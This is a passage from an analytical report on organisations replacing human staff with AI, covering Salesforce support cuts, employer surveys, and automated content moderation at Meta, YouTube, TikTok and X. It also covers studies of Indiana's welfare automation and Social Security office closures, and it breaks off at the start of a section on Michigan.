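Salesforce sells customer-management software, including AI agents called Agentforce. It put Agentforce on its own help site in October 2024. At the end of August 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* that he had cut the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads". He said the AI agents and the human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with similar satisfaction scores.

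Salesforce gave a milder explanation. It said that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases, that the company no longer needed to fill support engineering jobs when people left, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into areas such as sales and professional services. Those transfers leave most of the 4,000-job reduction unexplained. Ordinary turnover could hardly account for the rest if the reduction took place after October 2024, because more than a third of the team would have had to leave within ten months. Either Salesforce also dismissed people or ended contracts, or Benioff was counting over a longer period.

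Salesforce says its AI was handling the cases before the company cut the jobs, so the cut was not anticipatory. If that is accurate, it is the strongest example here of a company reducing staff after its AI had been shown to work. But customers who believe this account are more likely to buy Agentforce, and only Salesforce has the satisfaction scores. Scores from people who finished a conversation also leave out anyone who gave up on the AI agent. Social Security's surveys of callers have a similar problem.

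Salesforce was recruiting salespeople to sell AI agents while it shrank its support team, so Benioff's interview did not signal the end of hiring. The company was moving money between kinds of work as well as saving it.

### Did the AI come first?

Three well-known companies cannot show what is typical, so several organisations have surveyed employers. The most relevant survey is by Thomas Davenport, who teaches management at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, who heads an institute that works with companies on getting value from AI. They surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide in December 2025 and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in January 2026 as *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*. Sixty percent said their organisations had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, and another 29 percent said theirs were hiring fewer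 people than usual for the same reason. Only 2 percent said their organisations had made large reductions because of AI they were already using.

Large cuts made in anticipation of AI stood at 21 percent, compared with 2 percent for large cuts based on AI's actual results, a ratio of about ten to one. People often quote the 60 percent figure beside the 2 percent, but the 60 percent also includes small cuts.

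Surveys by other organisations found much lower figures for staff cuts of any kind. In October 2025, Gartner, a research and advisory company, asked 321 heads of customer service whether AI had led them to reduce the number of agents, and one in five said it had. More than half said they were handling more customers with about the same staff. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which has no commercial interest in the results, surveyed firms in its region in August 2025. About 1 percent of service firms said they had laid people off because of AI in the previous six months, though 13 percent expected to do so in the next six. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), central bank and university economists surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years.

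| Survey | Who answered | What they answered about | Result | What the sponsor or author sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davenport and Srinivasan | 1,006 executives | Reductions in anticipation of AI, and after actual use | 21 percent made large cuts in anticipation, 2 percent after use | Advice on AI |
| Gartner | 321 customer service leaders | Fewer agents because of AI | 20 percent | Research and advice |
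| New York Fed | Firms in its region | Layoffs because of AI in six months | 1 percent of service firms | Nothing |
| Orgvue | Over 1,000 senior managers | Redundancies from AI, and whether they were wrong | 39 percent made some; 55 percent of those admitted wrong decisions | Workforce-planning software |
| Careerminds | 600 personnel managers at firms with AI layoffs | Share of the jobs since refilled | About a third had refilled more than half | Help for dismissed employees |

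Davenport and Srinivasan's figure of 60 percent and the New York Fed's 1 percent cannot both describe the same economy. The New York Fed's sample contains many small firms, which rarely lay anyone off, and its survey covered only six months. Davenport and Srinivasan's survey covered organisations that were more likely to have an AI strategy, and its phrase "in anticipation of AI" is loose enough to include cuts that an executive wanted anyway. The 60 percent is therefore probably a poor estimate of how many firms have cut staff over AI. The ratio of cuts made in anticipation of AI to cuts based on proven AI is more useful, because the same people answered both questions, although the loose wording of the first question would inflate that too.

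The figures on regret need similar care. Orgvue's survey, from early 2025, is the usual source for the claim that most companies regret replacing people with AI. Only 39 percent of its respondents had made AI-related redundancies, and 55 percent of those admitted wrong decisions, which is about 21 percent of the whole sample. A wrong decision can also mean dismissing the wrong people rather than too many. Orgvue sells software for planning which jobs a company needs, so managers who regret their last plan are potential customers. Late in 2025 the research company Forrester also said that 55 percent of employers regretted AI layoffs. The matching figure may be a coincidence, but it would be unwise to count it as independent evidence.

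An early 2026 survey by Careerminds, which helps dismissed employees find new jobs, came closer to measuring reversals because it asked whether companies had refilled jobs rather than whether they regretted cutting them. It covered only companies that had made AI-related layoffs, so it doesn't show how common the layoffs or the reversals are among employers in general. Gartner has predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire people to do similar work, perhaps under other job titles. News stories sometimes present this forecast as a finding.

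AI agents have also improved a great deal since most of these surveys, which recorded decisions made in 2024 and 2025. A manager who cut staff too early in 2025 may still have been right that AI would eventually do the work, and some of the jobs that companies refilled then may since have become unnecessary.

### What 208,000 layoffs measure

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, explains that the count includes only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI. The count therefore depends on the reasons companies gave, and a company can have several motives for citing AI.

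Investors may respond better to a company that says its software lets it employ fewer people than to one that admits its sales are falling or that it hired too many people in 2021. Resume.org, which sells help with job applications, surveyed 1,000 American hiring managers at the end of 2025. Fifty-nine percent said they stressed AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people received it better than financial trouble. Since March 2025, New York has required companies that give the state advance notice of mass layoffs to say whether automation is a reason. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of about 160 companies had said it was, although some, such as Amazon, had talked publicly about AI and job losses. The companies may have read the question narrowly, but they were more willing to credit AI in front of investors than on an official form.

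Offshoring may also explain job cuts at the Australian banks. In the same month that Commonwealth Bank announced the voice-bot redundancies, it cut 304 other jobs in Australia before creating 110 in India, according to Cyber Daily. Ell's *CBA under pressure over redundancies* reports that the union challenged 283 redundancies at the Fair Work Commission. The bank denied that any of those jobs were moving overseas. Angel Zhong, who teaches finance at RMIT University, called AI a "scapegoat" for older structural problems at the banks in Broker Daily's *Major bank job cuts due to 'longstanding structural issues'* (2025). A parliamentary committee had both AI and offshoring on its agenda when it questioned the heads of the four largest banks in November 2026. Its chair, Ed Husic, complained before the hearing that the banks were sending work offshore while announcing healthy profits, according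 to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

The monthly figures also seem to reflect how employers explain job cuts more than what AI can do. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that American employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, a fall of 97 percent. AI's ability to do people's jobs did not fall by anything like that much over the same period. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and companies may have found other reasons more convincing as the economy weakened. Employers now cite market and economic conditions more often than any other reason for their 2026 cuts.

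AI may still have caused some of these cuts. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Goldman research suggesting that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns. A company that automated a task in a good year may keep the staff until a bad one, then blame the economy. Others have reason not to mention AI because of unions, regulators or customers. The 208,000 figure could therefore overstate or understate the number of jobs AI has displaced.

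Goldman's count of 208,000 job losses is likely to be least reliable in customer service. Goldman names this as one of the fields where AI is holding back employment, but the count excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which are the easiest ways to shrink a call centre. The count works out at about 5,000 a month, while Goldman's separate model of the net effect on employment put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June 2026. Companies have not begun to dismiss people in large numbers, and *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects another year of little hiring and little firing. In such a market, a call centre where a third of the agents leave each year can become much smaller without adding to the count.

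Andy Challenger, whose firm keeps the monthly count, has given a further reason for cuts. Even where AI is not taking over the work, companies are spending on AI the money that used to pay for the jobs. A company that dismisses agents to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, even if no AI can do their work. If service then suffers and managers propose using the new systems to repair it, that would be an almost pure case of self-created necessity. It would also be very hard to detect from outside, because the company would record the layoffs under cost and the AI under investment.

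### Cost, performance or shortage

None of the three companies said it needed AI because it was short of agents. Klarna cited cost and its assistant's speed, Commonwealth Bank cited fewer calls, and Salesforce cited fewer support cases. HMRC, by contrast, closed a helpline and told callers to go online because it could not answer them all. When Klarna and Commonwealth Bank found they had cut too far, both returned to human agents, which is the opposite of what the pattern of self-created necessity predicts.

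It is much easier to find companies that cut staff in anticipation of AI than companies that then used the resulting queue to argue for more AI. Commonwealth Bank made such cuts, and Klarna's hiring freeze may have been partly an example. Executives surveyed by Davenport and Srinivasan reported anticipatory cuts ten times as often as large cuts that followed results. The published record on customer service contains many forecasts and several failures, but hardly any companies that openly used the queue to argue for more AI.

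Companies have less need than public agencies to justify handing decisions to AI by citing a necessity they created. A benefits office owes each claimant a decision, so it has to explain why a machine is making it, and an emergency is a good explanation. A payments company can say that the machine is cheaper. The exceptions are probably businesses such as banks and insurers, which must meet a standard of service set by law or contract and could use a staff shortage as an excuse for missing it.

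The evidence could also be missing some cases. The surveys covered cuts made after adopting AI or in expectation of it, so they would miss a company that cut its agents to save money in 2024 and bought an AI system in 2026 because calls were going unanswered. The three companies are famous because they boasted about their AI or had to retract a plan. At Commonwealth Bank, 45 employees exposed the mistake within a month with the help of a union, a tribunal and colleagues who could see the overtime rota. An agent whose employer loses a contract has little chance of bringing such a case, and nobody brings one over a vacancy that the company never advertised.

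## Platform records in content moderation

Social media companies publish more about their moderation than other companies do about their call centres. Content moderation means checking what people post against a platform's rules and the law, then removing, hiding or labelling whatever breaks them. The largest platforms regularly report how much content they removed and how much of it their software found, and some report how many removals they later reversed. They publish much less about the people who moderate the content.

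People and software share the work of content moderation. Software compares new posts with copies of material the platform has already banned, and estimates how likely other posts are to break a rule. It decides by itself to remove some posts, and flags doubtful ones as a recommendation to human reviewers. Many of these reviewers work for contractors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Users can appeal a removal, and a reviewer may then look at the post again. Other employees write the rules, and annotators label the examples that companies use to train their software and measure its mistakes.

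*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and that automated systems removed more than 97 percent of them. That percentage excludes harmful videos that nobody found and includes harmless ones that the software removed by mistake. It can also rise because moderators find fewer harmful videos. If software removes 97 harmful videos and moderators remove three, the automated share is 97 percent. If the company then cuts moderators and the remaining ones find only one, the share rises to 99 percent while two more harmful videos stay online.

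### The argument from volume

Platforms can argue that they need AI because of the volume of content, without mentioning a staff shortage. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter on Facebook and Instagram. At ten seconds an item, one reviewer could check about 180,000 items a quarter, so Meta would need more than a million reviewers to check 200 billion items once. No platform has ever employed close to that many, so staff cuts did not create this need.

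A critic could answer that the platforms created the need for AI moderation in another way, by letting anyone publish instantly and for free. That is true, but the remedy would be a smaller or slower platform, and rehiring moderators would barely help. AI also adds to the problem. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* points out that people around the world now have much better tools for creating and altering content.

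Volume is a good reason to automate the first check, but a poor one for automating appeals. YouTube received about 325,000 appeals against video removals in the second quarter of 2020, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. If each appeal took ten minutes, about 110 full-time reviewers could have handled them all.

### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020 YouTube and Facebook sent their reviewers home because of the Covid-19 pandemic and relied more on software. The episode works as a natural experiment because neither company made the change out of a belief that the software was ready. The software of 2020 was far weaker than today's, so its error rates are no guide to current ones, but the records show which parts of the work depended on people.

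According to *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, YouTube had to either remove only the videos its remaining reviewers had time to check, which would leave more harmful ones online, or let software remove videos unchecked, which would take down more harmless ones. It chose the second option. Removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, and removals for suspected violent extremism or danger to children more than tripled. To limit the damage, YouTube mostly withheld strikes, its formal penalties, when no person had reviewed the video.

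Uploaders won 25 percent of their appeals in the first quarter and 50 percent in the second. This does not mean that half of all removals were wrong, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they will win. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, or 1.4 percent of those it removed, up from 0.7 percent the quarter before. This probably understates the error rate, because most uploaders never appealed. Many had little reason to, since 42 percent of the removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

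At Facebook, software made up for the missing reviewers in some categories and not in others. Removals and other actions against hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million after the company extended its automation to more languages. Actions against posts about suicide and self-injury fell, as did those against child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, attributed these falls to having fewer reviewers in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* sets out the figures for the first half of the year, and Rosen gave those for the third quarter in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*:

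| Items acted on in 2020 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram, child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook, child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |

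The Instagram self-injury figures are the most striking, with actions falling 79 percent and fully recovering one quarter later. Fewer actions could mean that people posted less of this material. That is unlikely for child abuse, because suspected cases reported to an American clearing house more than doubled in March from a year earlier, according to Silicon Republic. The recovery is harder to interpret because reviewers had begun to return, but Rosen also credited better software.

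Facebook's self-injury figures are weaker evidence. They fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 in the second quarter, but they had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, before the reviewers went home. The company later revised some of them, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*.

Part of the fall came from matching software's reliance on human decisions. When a reviewer identifies a harmful image, the software can remove identical and nearly identical copies. Fewer human decisions therefore mean fewer automatic removals too, an effect that Facebook said "compounds after a while". Counting such removals as the software's work understates the reviewers' contribution.

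Facebook also stopped hearing most appeals. Users could say they disagreed with a decision, but Facebook warned them that it probably would not review the post again. YouTube's appeals showed how often its software was wrong in the cases people contested, and Facebook had no comparable figure. In one sign of trouble, Facebook restored, without any appeal, 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content, about 6 percent as many as it acted on that quarter. The company also could not calculate how common violent content or adult nudity was on its platform, because it had prioritized removing harmful posts over measuring them. The shortage of reviewers had made Facebook depend on software and left it with less evidence about how well the software worked.

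By September 2020 YouTube was bringing more human reviewers back, according to Tubefilter (2020). Both companies could do this within months because they had sent their reviewers home without disbanding the teams.

### Meta replaces its contractors

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, promised to rely less on automated scanning. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said using it for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes". By May, according to a report on the public radio station WYSU (2025), the company was saying that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, outperformed people in some policy areas. It said the models would free reviewers to concentrate on content that needed their expertise.

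In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). It promised to do so only once the systems "consistently perform better than our current methods". If Meta keeps that promise, it will be doing the opposite of cutting human review in anticipation of better AI. Meta also said in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would compare each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers.

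Meta's early test results were good:

- The AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes.
- It stopped 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had caught.
- User reports about accounts impersonating the most affected celebrities fell by more than 80 percent.
- Views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by 7 percent.

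Only the result for sexual solicitation compares AI with people on both missed violations and mistakes. The scam figure does not include a count of legitimate messages or accounts that the system blocked. Better software could have reduced impersonation even if the number of reviewers had stayed the same. Meta chose which results to publish and described them as early.

The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to Meta's human reviewers. For some types of content, Meta planned to raise the share above 90 percent by the end of the year. Meta said the models made 13 percent fewer errors than people and found 10 percent more violations. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* both summarise the report,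 but only The Decoder dates the change, to 2025. If that is right, Meta had already moved half of the requests before it published its condition in March. It may have applied the same standard privately, but outsiders could not hold it to that.

An average improvement of 13 percent can also include worse results for some users. Suppose reviewers make ten errors in every 100 decisions, and the AI doubles that rate in languages that account for 5 percent of decisions. If it reduces errors by 19 percent everywhere else, the overall rate still falls by 13 percent. Meta could show whether errors rose in any language by publishing results for each one.

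Employees told the Financial Times that the change was happening too fast, that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejects the criticism. People inside the company said the main purpose was to save billions of dollars a year to help pay for Meta's enormous investments in AI, while Meta says it wants better moderation. Neither explanation relies on a shortage of reviewers. If the insiders are right, Meta fits Andy Challenger's description of a company cutting jobs to pay for AI.

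*Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) describes a company-wide plan under which Meta considered shrinking some teams by up to 60 percent. Meta cancelled the second wave of layoffs after its AI agents achieved less than it had hoped. That decision protected Meta's own employees, whereas the moderation cuts fall first on contractors.

### TikTok and X

TikTok has cut moderators in several countries for two years running. In August 2025 it announced that it would lay off hundreds in London. In July 2026 it cut more trust and safety staff in Singapore, and media reports described other cuts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). The next month it announced that it would close its Nashville office and cut 250 jobs, which affected moderators (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville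 office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026). In Dublin it planned to cut about 300 workers overall, even after creating 320 new posts (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026).

TikTok's reasons for cutting moderators have varied. It described the American cuts as a reorganisation to improve efficiency while keeping users safe, according to Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026). TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* links the layoffs of hundreds of moderators to the company's move to AI.

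The job cuts have other possible explanations. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that the platforms have moved some of their European moderation work to other countries as well as turning to AI, so some of the lost jobs still exist there. TikTok announced its London cuts about a week before moderators were due to vote on union recognition. It rejects the accusation that it was trying to break the union.

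X, formerly Twitter, made its largest cuts before it had language models to do the work. Elon Musk dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees soon after he bought the company in October 2022. He wrote that there was "no choice" because it was losing more than $4 million a day. His purchase had also just added about $13 billion to the company's debt, so he had created some of its financial need himself. In December the head of trust and safety, Ella Irwin, told Reuters that the company was relying more on automation and dropping some manual reviews. X therefore followed the sequence of self-created necessity more closely than Meta did, because it cut staff before it increased automation. But Musk used necessity to justify the dismissals, not the automation, which Irwin presented as a way to act faster.

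### Checking the companies' figures

Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content on Facebook and Instagram. This is a percentage of everything people posted, so it doesn't show how often removals are wrong, which a person whose post has disappeared would rather know. If a platform removed 0.15 percent of all posts and got half of those removals wrong, it would have wrongly removed only 0.075 percent of its content. Out of 200 billion posts, that would be 150 million mistakes.

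The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, gives outsiders better data. Platforms must submit each decision to restrict content to a public database, stating the reason and whether they used automation. They must also report error rates for their automated systems and the number of moderators for each official EU language. The staffing figures can reveal cuts that a company has not announced. In May 2024 the European Commission used them to show that X had almost 20 percent fewer moderators than it had reported the previous October and covered seven EU languages, down from eleven.

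The companies still supply all these data themselves. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues audited 353 million entries from the database's first hundred days and found many inconsistencies, most of all in X's entries. The database also records only the posts that platforms acted on, so it cannot show what they missed.

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, can examine individual mistakes closely. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer because its photographs showed nipples, although the rules allowed such images for raising awareness. Instagram restored the post after the Board took up the case, and the Board criticised the lack of human oversight. Such cases show how a system fails and whether a person would have noticed, but the Board hears too few to estimate how often mistakes occur.

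News reports can help find problems but are a poor way to count them. *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), part of the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classifies one article about the change at Meta as background information because the article describes no harm. People whose posts are wrongly removed may never learn why, and are even less likely to tell a journalist.

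Moderators and their unions know what the work involves, how staffing has changed and which kinds of posts the software misses. Lynda Ouazar, who spent three years as a moderator at TikTok, told Elton that people "protect the public" from what the algorithms let through. Moderators have jobs to defend. They also mostly see posts that are hard to classify automatically, so their experience exaggerates the software's overall error rate. But those posts matter most when a company decides whether it can do without moderators.

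Ouazar's account also contains a strong argument for automation. She removed videos of child sexual exploitation, rape, terrorism and self-harm. A company that spares people from watching such videos has done something good, whatever its financial motives. Returning this work to people would mean hiring them for a job that can be much worse than the office work in the earlier cases.

### If review had to return to people

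In some languages, Meta would have no earlier standard of moderation to return to. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while its earlier methods covered about 80 languages. In the newly covered languages, AI may be the first real moderation users have had, and Meta may have nobody who can check it. In the languages Meta already covered, experienced reviewers know local politics, slang and insults, and they take this knowledge with them when a contract ends. A new team can be given a list of banned words, but the list will soon be out of date.

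Companies also need people to check the AI. Platforms estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, by having reviewers label a random sample of views. Those labels can reveal violations that the enforcement software missed. Meta now plans to use AI to help with this measurement too.

Suppose 20 in every 10,000 views involve banned content, and eight of the 20 use new slang that the enforcement AI does not recognise. Human reviewers would report a prevalence of 0.20 percent. An AI that measured prevalence but also missed the slang would report 0.12 percent. If views containing the slang then doubled to 16, the reviewers' figure would rise to 0.28 percent, while the AI's figure would stay at 0.12 percent and show no problem.

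Measuring with a different model would help only if the two models did not make the same mistakes. Meta's enforcement models were trained on past decisions by human reviewers, so a second model trained on those decisions could easily repeat their mistakes. Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Test results for one model may not hold for another, so each switch requires a new comparison, preferably against recent human decisions.

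Measurements that rely on human reviewers can also be inaccurate. The measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent at the end of 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and working methods, which affected how they labelled the samples. AI would probably label samples more consistently, but it could still make systematic errors.

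Keeping this human check would take little labor compared with reviewing everything by hand. To estimate a prevalence *p* to within a tenth of its value with 95 percent confidence, a company needs a random sample of about 3.84 ÷ (*p* × 0.1²) views. In 2020 hate speech made up about one in a thousand views on Facebook, so the sample would need about 384,000 views. At 30 seconds a view, six or seven full-time reviewers could label them in a quarter. Separate estimates for 50 languages would take about 320 people, or fewer if the company sampled more heavily where it expected violations. The same people could help train new reviewers if the AI failed.

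Appeals are another reason to keep experienced staff. Meta says people will make the final decision when someone appeals against the loss of an account. Users can still appeal against the removal of a single post, but Meta does not promise that a person will decide those appeals. The Digital Services Act does not let platforms in the EU decide such complaints by automation alone. Staff who hear appeals need enough time and knowledge to disagree with the AI.

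Companies may find it hard to get human reviewers back after letting them go. In 2020 Facebook could call on reviewers who were waiting at home and already knew its rules. In February 2026 Meta abruptly ended a major contract, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). After a contract ends, the contractor may reassign or dismiss its staff, and Meta would have to find and train a new team while the AI kept making mistakes.

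## Experiments on withdrawing people and on keeping skills

The audits of HMRC could not show how long callers would have waited if the staff had stayed. To estimate that, researchers need a comparison group of similar people or places that the change reached later or not at all. The 2020 moderation records lack such a group because the platforms sent reviewers home everywhere at about the same time.

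Suppose a county replaces its welfare caseworkers with a website and a call centre. Over the next year, a recession begins and the number of people on food aid there rises from 1,000 to 1,020. In a similar county that kept its caseworkers, the number rises from 1,000 to 1,200. If the automated county would otherwise have followed the same path, automation kept 180 people off food aid, or 15 percent of those who would have had it, even though the county's total rose. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the numbers in the two counties would have risen in parallel without automation, which nobody can check directly.

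### Indiana's welfare offices

Indiana created almost exactly this comparison by accident. Its governor, Mitch Daniels, considered the state's welfare system wasteful and prone to fraud, and wanted to modernise it. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications. Before then, a local caseworker guided each family through the paperwork. Under the new system people applied online or by phone, and staff took tasks from a computerised queue, so callers spoke to a different person each time. The state still made the final decisions, and the same eligibility rules applied in every county.

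About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Counting staff would therefore have understated the loss of human capacity, much of which came from families no longer having one person who knew their case.

IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. Callers soon overwhelmed the call centres. The backlog of documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009, and the state halted the expansion that January. Thirty-three counties, including the one that contains Indianapolis, never got the system.

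Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared the 59 automated counties with 31 of the others, using records on nearly 3 million recipients. They left out the two most populous counties, which resembled none of the automated ones. Their basic equation was

log(*y*) = county effect + month effect + *βD* + population controls

where *y* is the number of people enrolled in a county in a given month, and *D* is 1 after automation and 0 before it. The county effect removes lasting differences, such as a poorer population, and the month effect removes anything that hit the whole state at once, such as the recession. What remains is *β*, the effect of the new system. A *β* of −0.10 means roughly 10 percent fewer people enrolled.

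| Fall in enrolment, percent | After one year | Average over three years | Approximate 95 percent range | Six years after rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid for families (TANF) | 24 | 19.0 | 8.5 to 29.4 | No difference |
| Food aid (SNAP) | 15 | 10.1 | 5.0 to 15.3 | 3, but could be chance |
| Health insurance (Medicaid) | 4 | 2.8 | −0.2 to 5.8 | 2 |

The ranges come from the standard errors for the three-year averages, which account for each county's separate history. But IBM's system arrived in whole regions at once. When Wu and Meyer accounted for that, the results for food and cash aid became less certain, though still significant at the 10 percent level, and the Medicaid result could have been due to chance.

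The benefits differ mainly in how often people must prove they still qualify. Families renew cash aid every six months, and most people renew Medicaid once a year. Cash-aid recipients are also poorer on average and might cope less well with paperwork, so Wu and Meyer followed people receiving all three benefits just before the rollout. In this group, enrolment in cash aid fell by 11.5 percent and in food aid by 4.2 percent, while Medicaid enrolment hardly changed. These people were more likely to lose the benefits that required more contact with the new system.

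One missing document could lead to a refusal, and the notices did not explain the mistake. Call-centre workers sometimes recommended premature refusals to make their processing look punctual. Even a small procedural change can cause eligible people to lose their benefits. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) studied food-aid recipients whose renewal interviews fell later in the process, which left less time to reschedule a missed interview. Later interviews reduced successful renewals by 22 percent. Most of those who dropped out soon enrolled again, which suggests that they had qualified all along.

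Economists have long argued that burdensome paperwork can be useful because it deters the people who need help least. Indiana's system did that when people first applied. New food-aid recipients in the automated counties had previously earned 8.9 percent less than the comparison would predict, so the applicants who gave up or failed were disproportionately better off. At renewal the system had the opposite effect. People who left food aid were 7.9 percent poorer than expected and 5.1 percent more likely to have a disabled person in the household. Enrolment fell furthest in the counties with the most poverty.

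Some of the people who lost benefits probably should not have had them. After 2008, overpayments of food aid fell sharply in Indiana compared with the rest of the country, and reducing fraud was one of the state's aims. The fall in overpayments was a gain, but it does not explain why people who left the programme were needier than usual.

Indiana cancelled its contract with IBM in December 2009 and returned eligibility work to local offices, where people could again meet a caseworker. Food-aid enrolment had started to recover a few months earlier, when IBM agreed to a plan to correct its performance. Even with caseworkers back, Medicaid enrolment was still 2 percent lower in the automated counties four years after the cancellation.

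The automated counties were poorer and more rural than the others, so the recession might have affected them differently. That is unlikely to explain the results, because food-aid enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years and comparisons with neighbouring states gave similar answers. A harder problem is that Indiana automated the work, outsourced it, moved the staff and abolished personal caseloads together, and the study cannot show how much harm a competent launch would have avoided.

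### When a Social Security office closes

Closing an office is a simpler change because it doesn't introduce new software. The Social Security Administration closed 118 field offices between 2000 and the mid-2010s, and closures peaked after Congress imposed automatic spending cuts in 2011. These offices help people apply for disability benefits, but state examiners elsewhere decide whether an applicant is disabled enough to qualify, so a closure didn't change the medical standard or who made the decision. The agency usually offered the staff jobs at other offices in the region.

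The agency tended to close offices that had fewer applicants and other offices nearby. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, therefore compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Nothing they could observe predicted which offices would close first. The study covered 1,110 postal areas that lost an office.

Disability applications fell by 10 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 4 to 16 percent. The number of people eventually awarded benefits fell by 16 percent, with a range of about 10 to 21 percent. Both effects lasted at least the two years the study covered.

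Awards fell by more than applications, which means that the closures put off people who would have qualified more than people who would not. Deshpande and Li measure this by how the chance of success changes for a person who applies:

(1 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.93

The chance fell by about 7 percent. If the closures had mainly deterred hopeless applications, the ratio would have been above 1.

Applications from people with the most severe conditions fell by only 3 percent, and those from people whom the agency would have turned down fell by 5 percent. The largest drop, 34 percent, was among people whom examiners refuse at first and then approve on appeal. These applicants have a good case but need help making it. Applications from people who had not finished high school fell by 14 percent, nearly three times the drop among college graduates.

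Deshpande and Li attribute 54 percent of the fall in applications to crowding at the remaining offices, only 4 percent to longer drives, and the rest to other burdens of switching offices. Average waits at the counter rose by about five minutes, and processing took over three days longer. The crowding also reduced awards by 9 percent in areas served by the neighbouring offices, where people had not lost their own office.

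The agency's recent practice of moving field-office staff to the phones could therefore harm people who give up at crowded counters, and its phone statistics would not show this.

Digital services replaced only a little of the lost help. Online applications rose by 14 percent from about three per area each quarter, while applications in person or by phone fell by 19 percent from about 37. The percentage fall in applicants was half as large in the programme for disabled people with a work history, which already accepted online applications, as in the one for poor disabled adults, which did not. Applicants to the first programme were also better off, so online access may not explain the whole difference. The agency has since put both applications online, so a closure today might do less damage.

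Whether the closures were worthwhile depends on who deserves benefits. Under the government's standard, Deshpande and Li estimate that the 118 closures cost society 5.4 times as much as it gained, for a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only the most severely disabled people deserve benefits, the closures come out as a net gain. The study's main weakness is that its results describe only the kind of office the agency chose to close. The researchers estimate that closing an average office would probably have done more harm.

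### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan case shows how an automated decision can go wrong. But the state switched its whole unemployment system at once, so there is no comparison group for estimating how many people the old system would have wronged.

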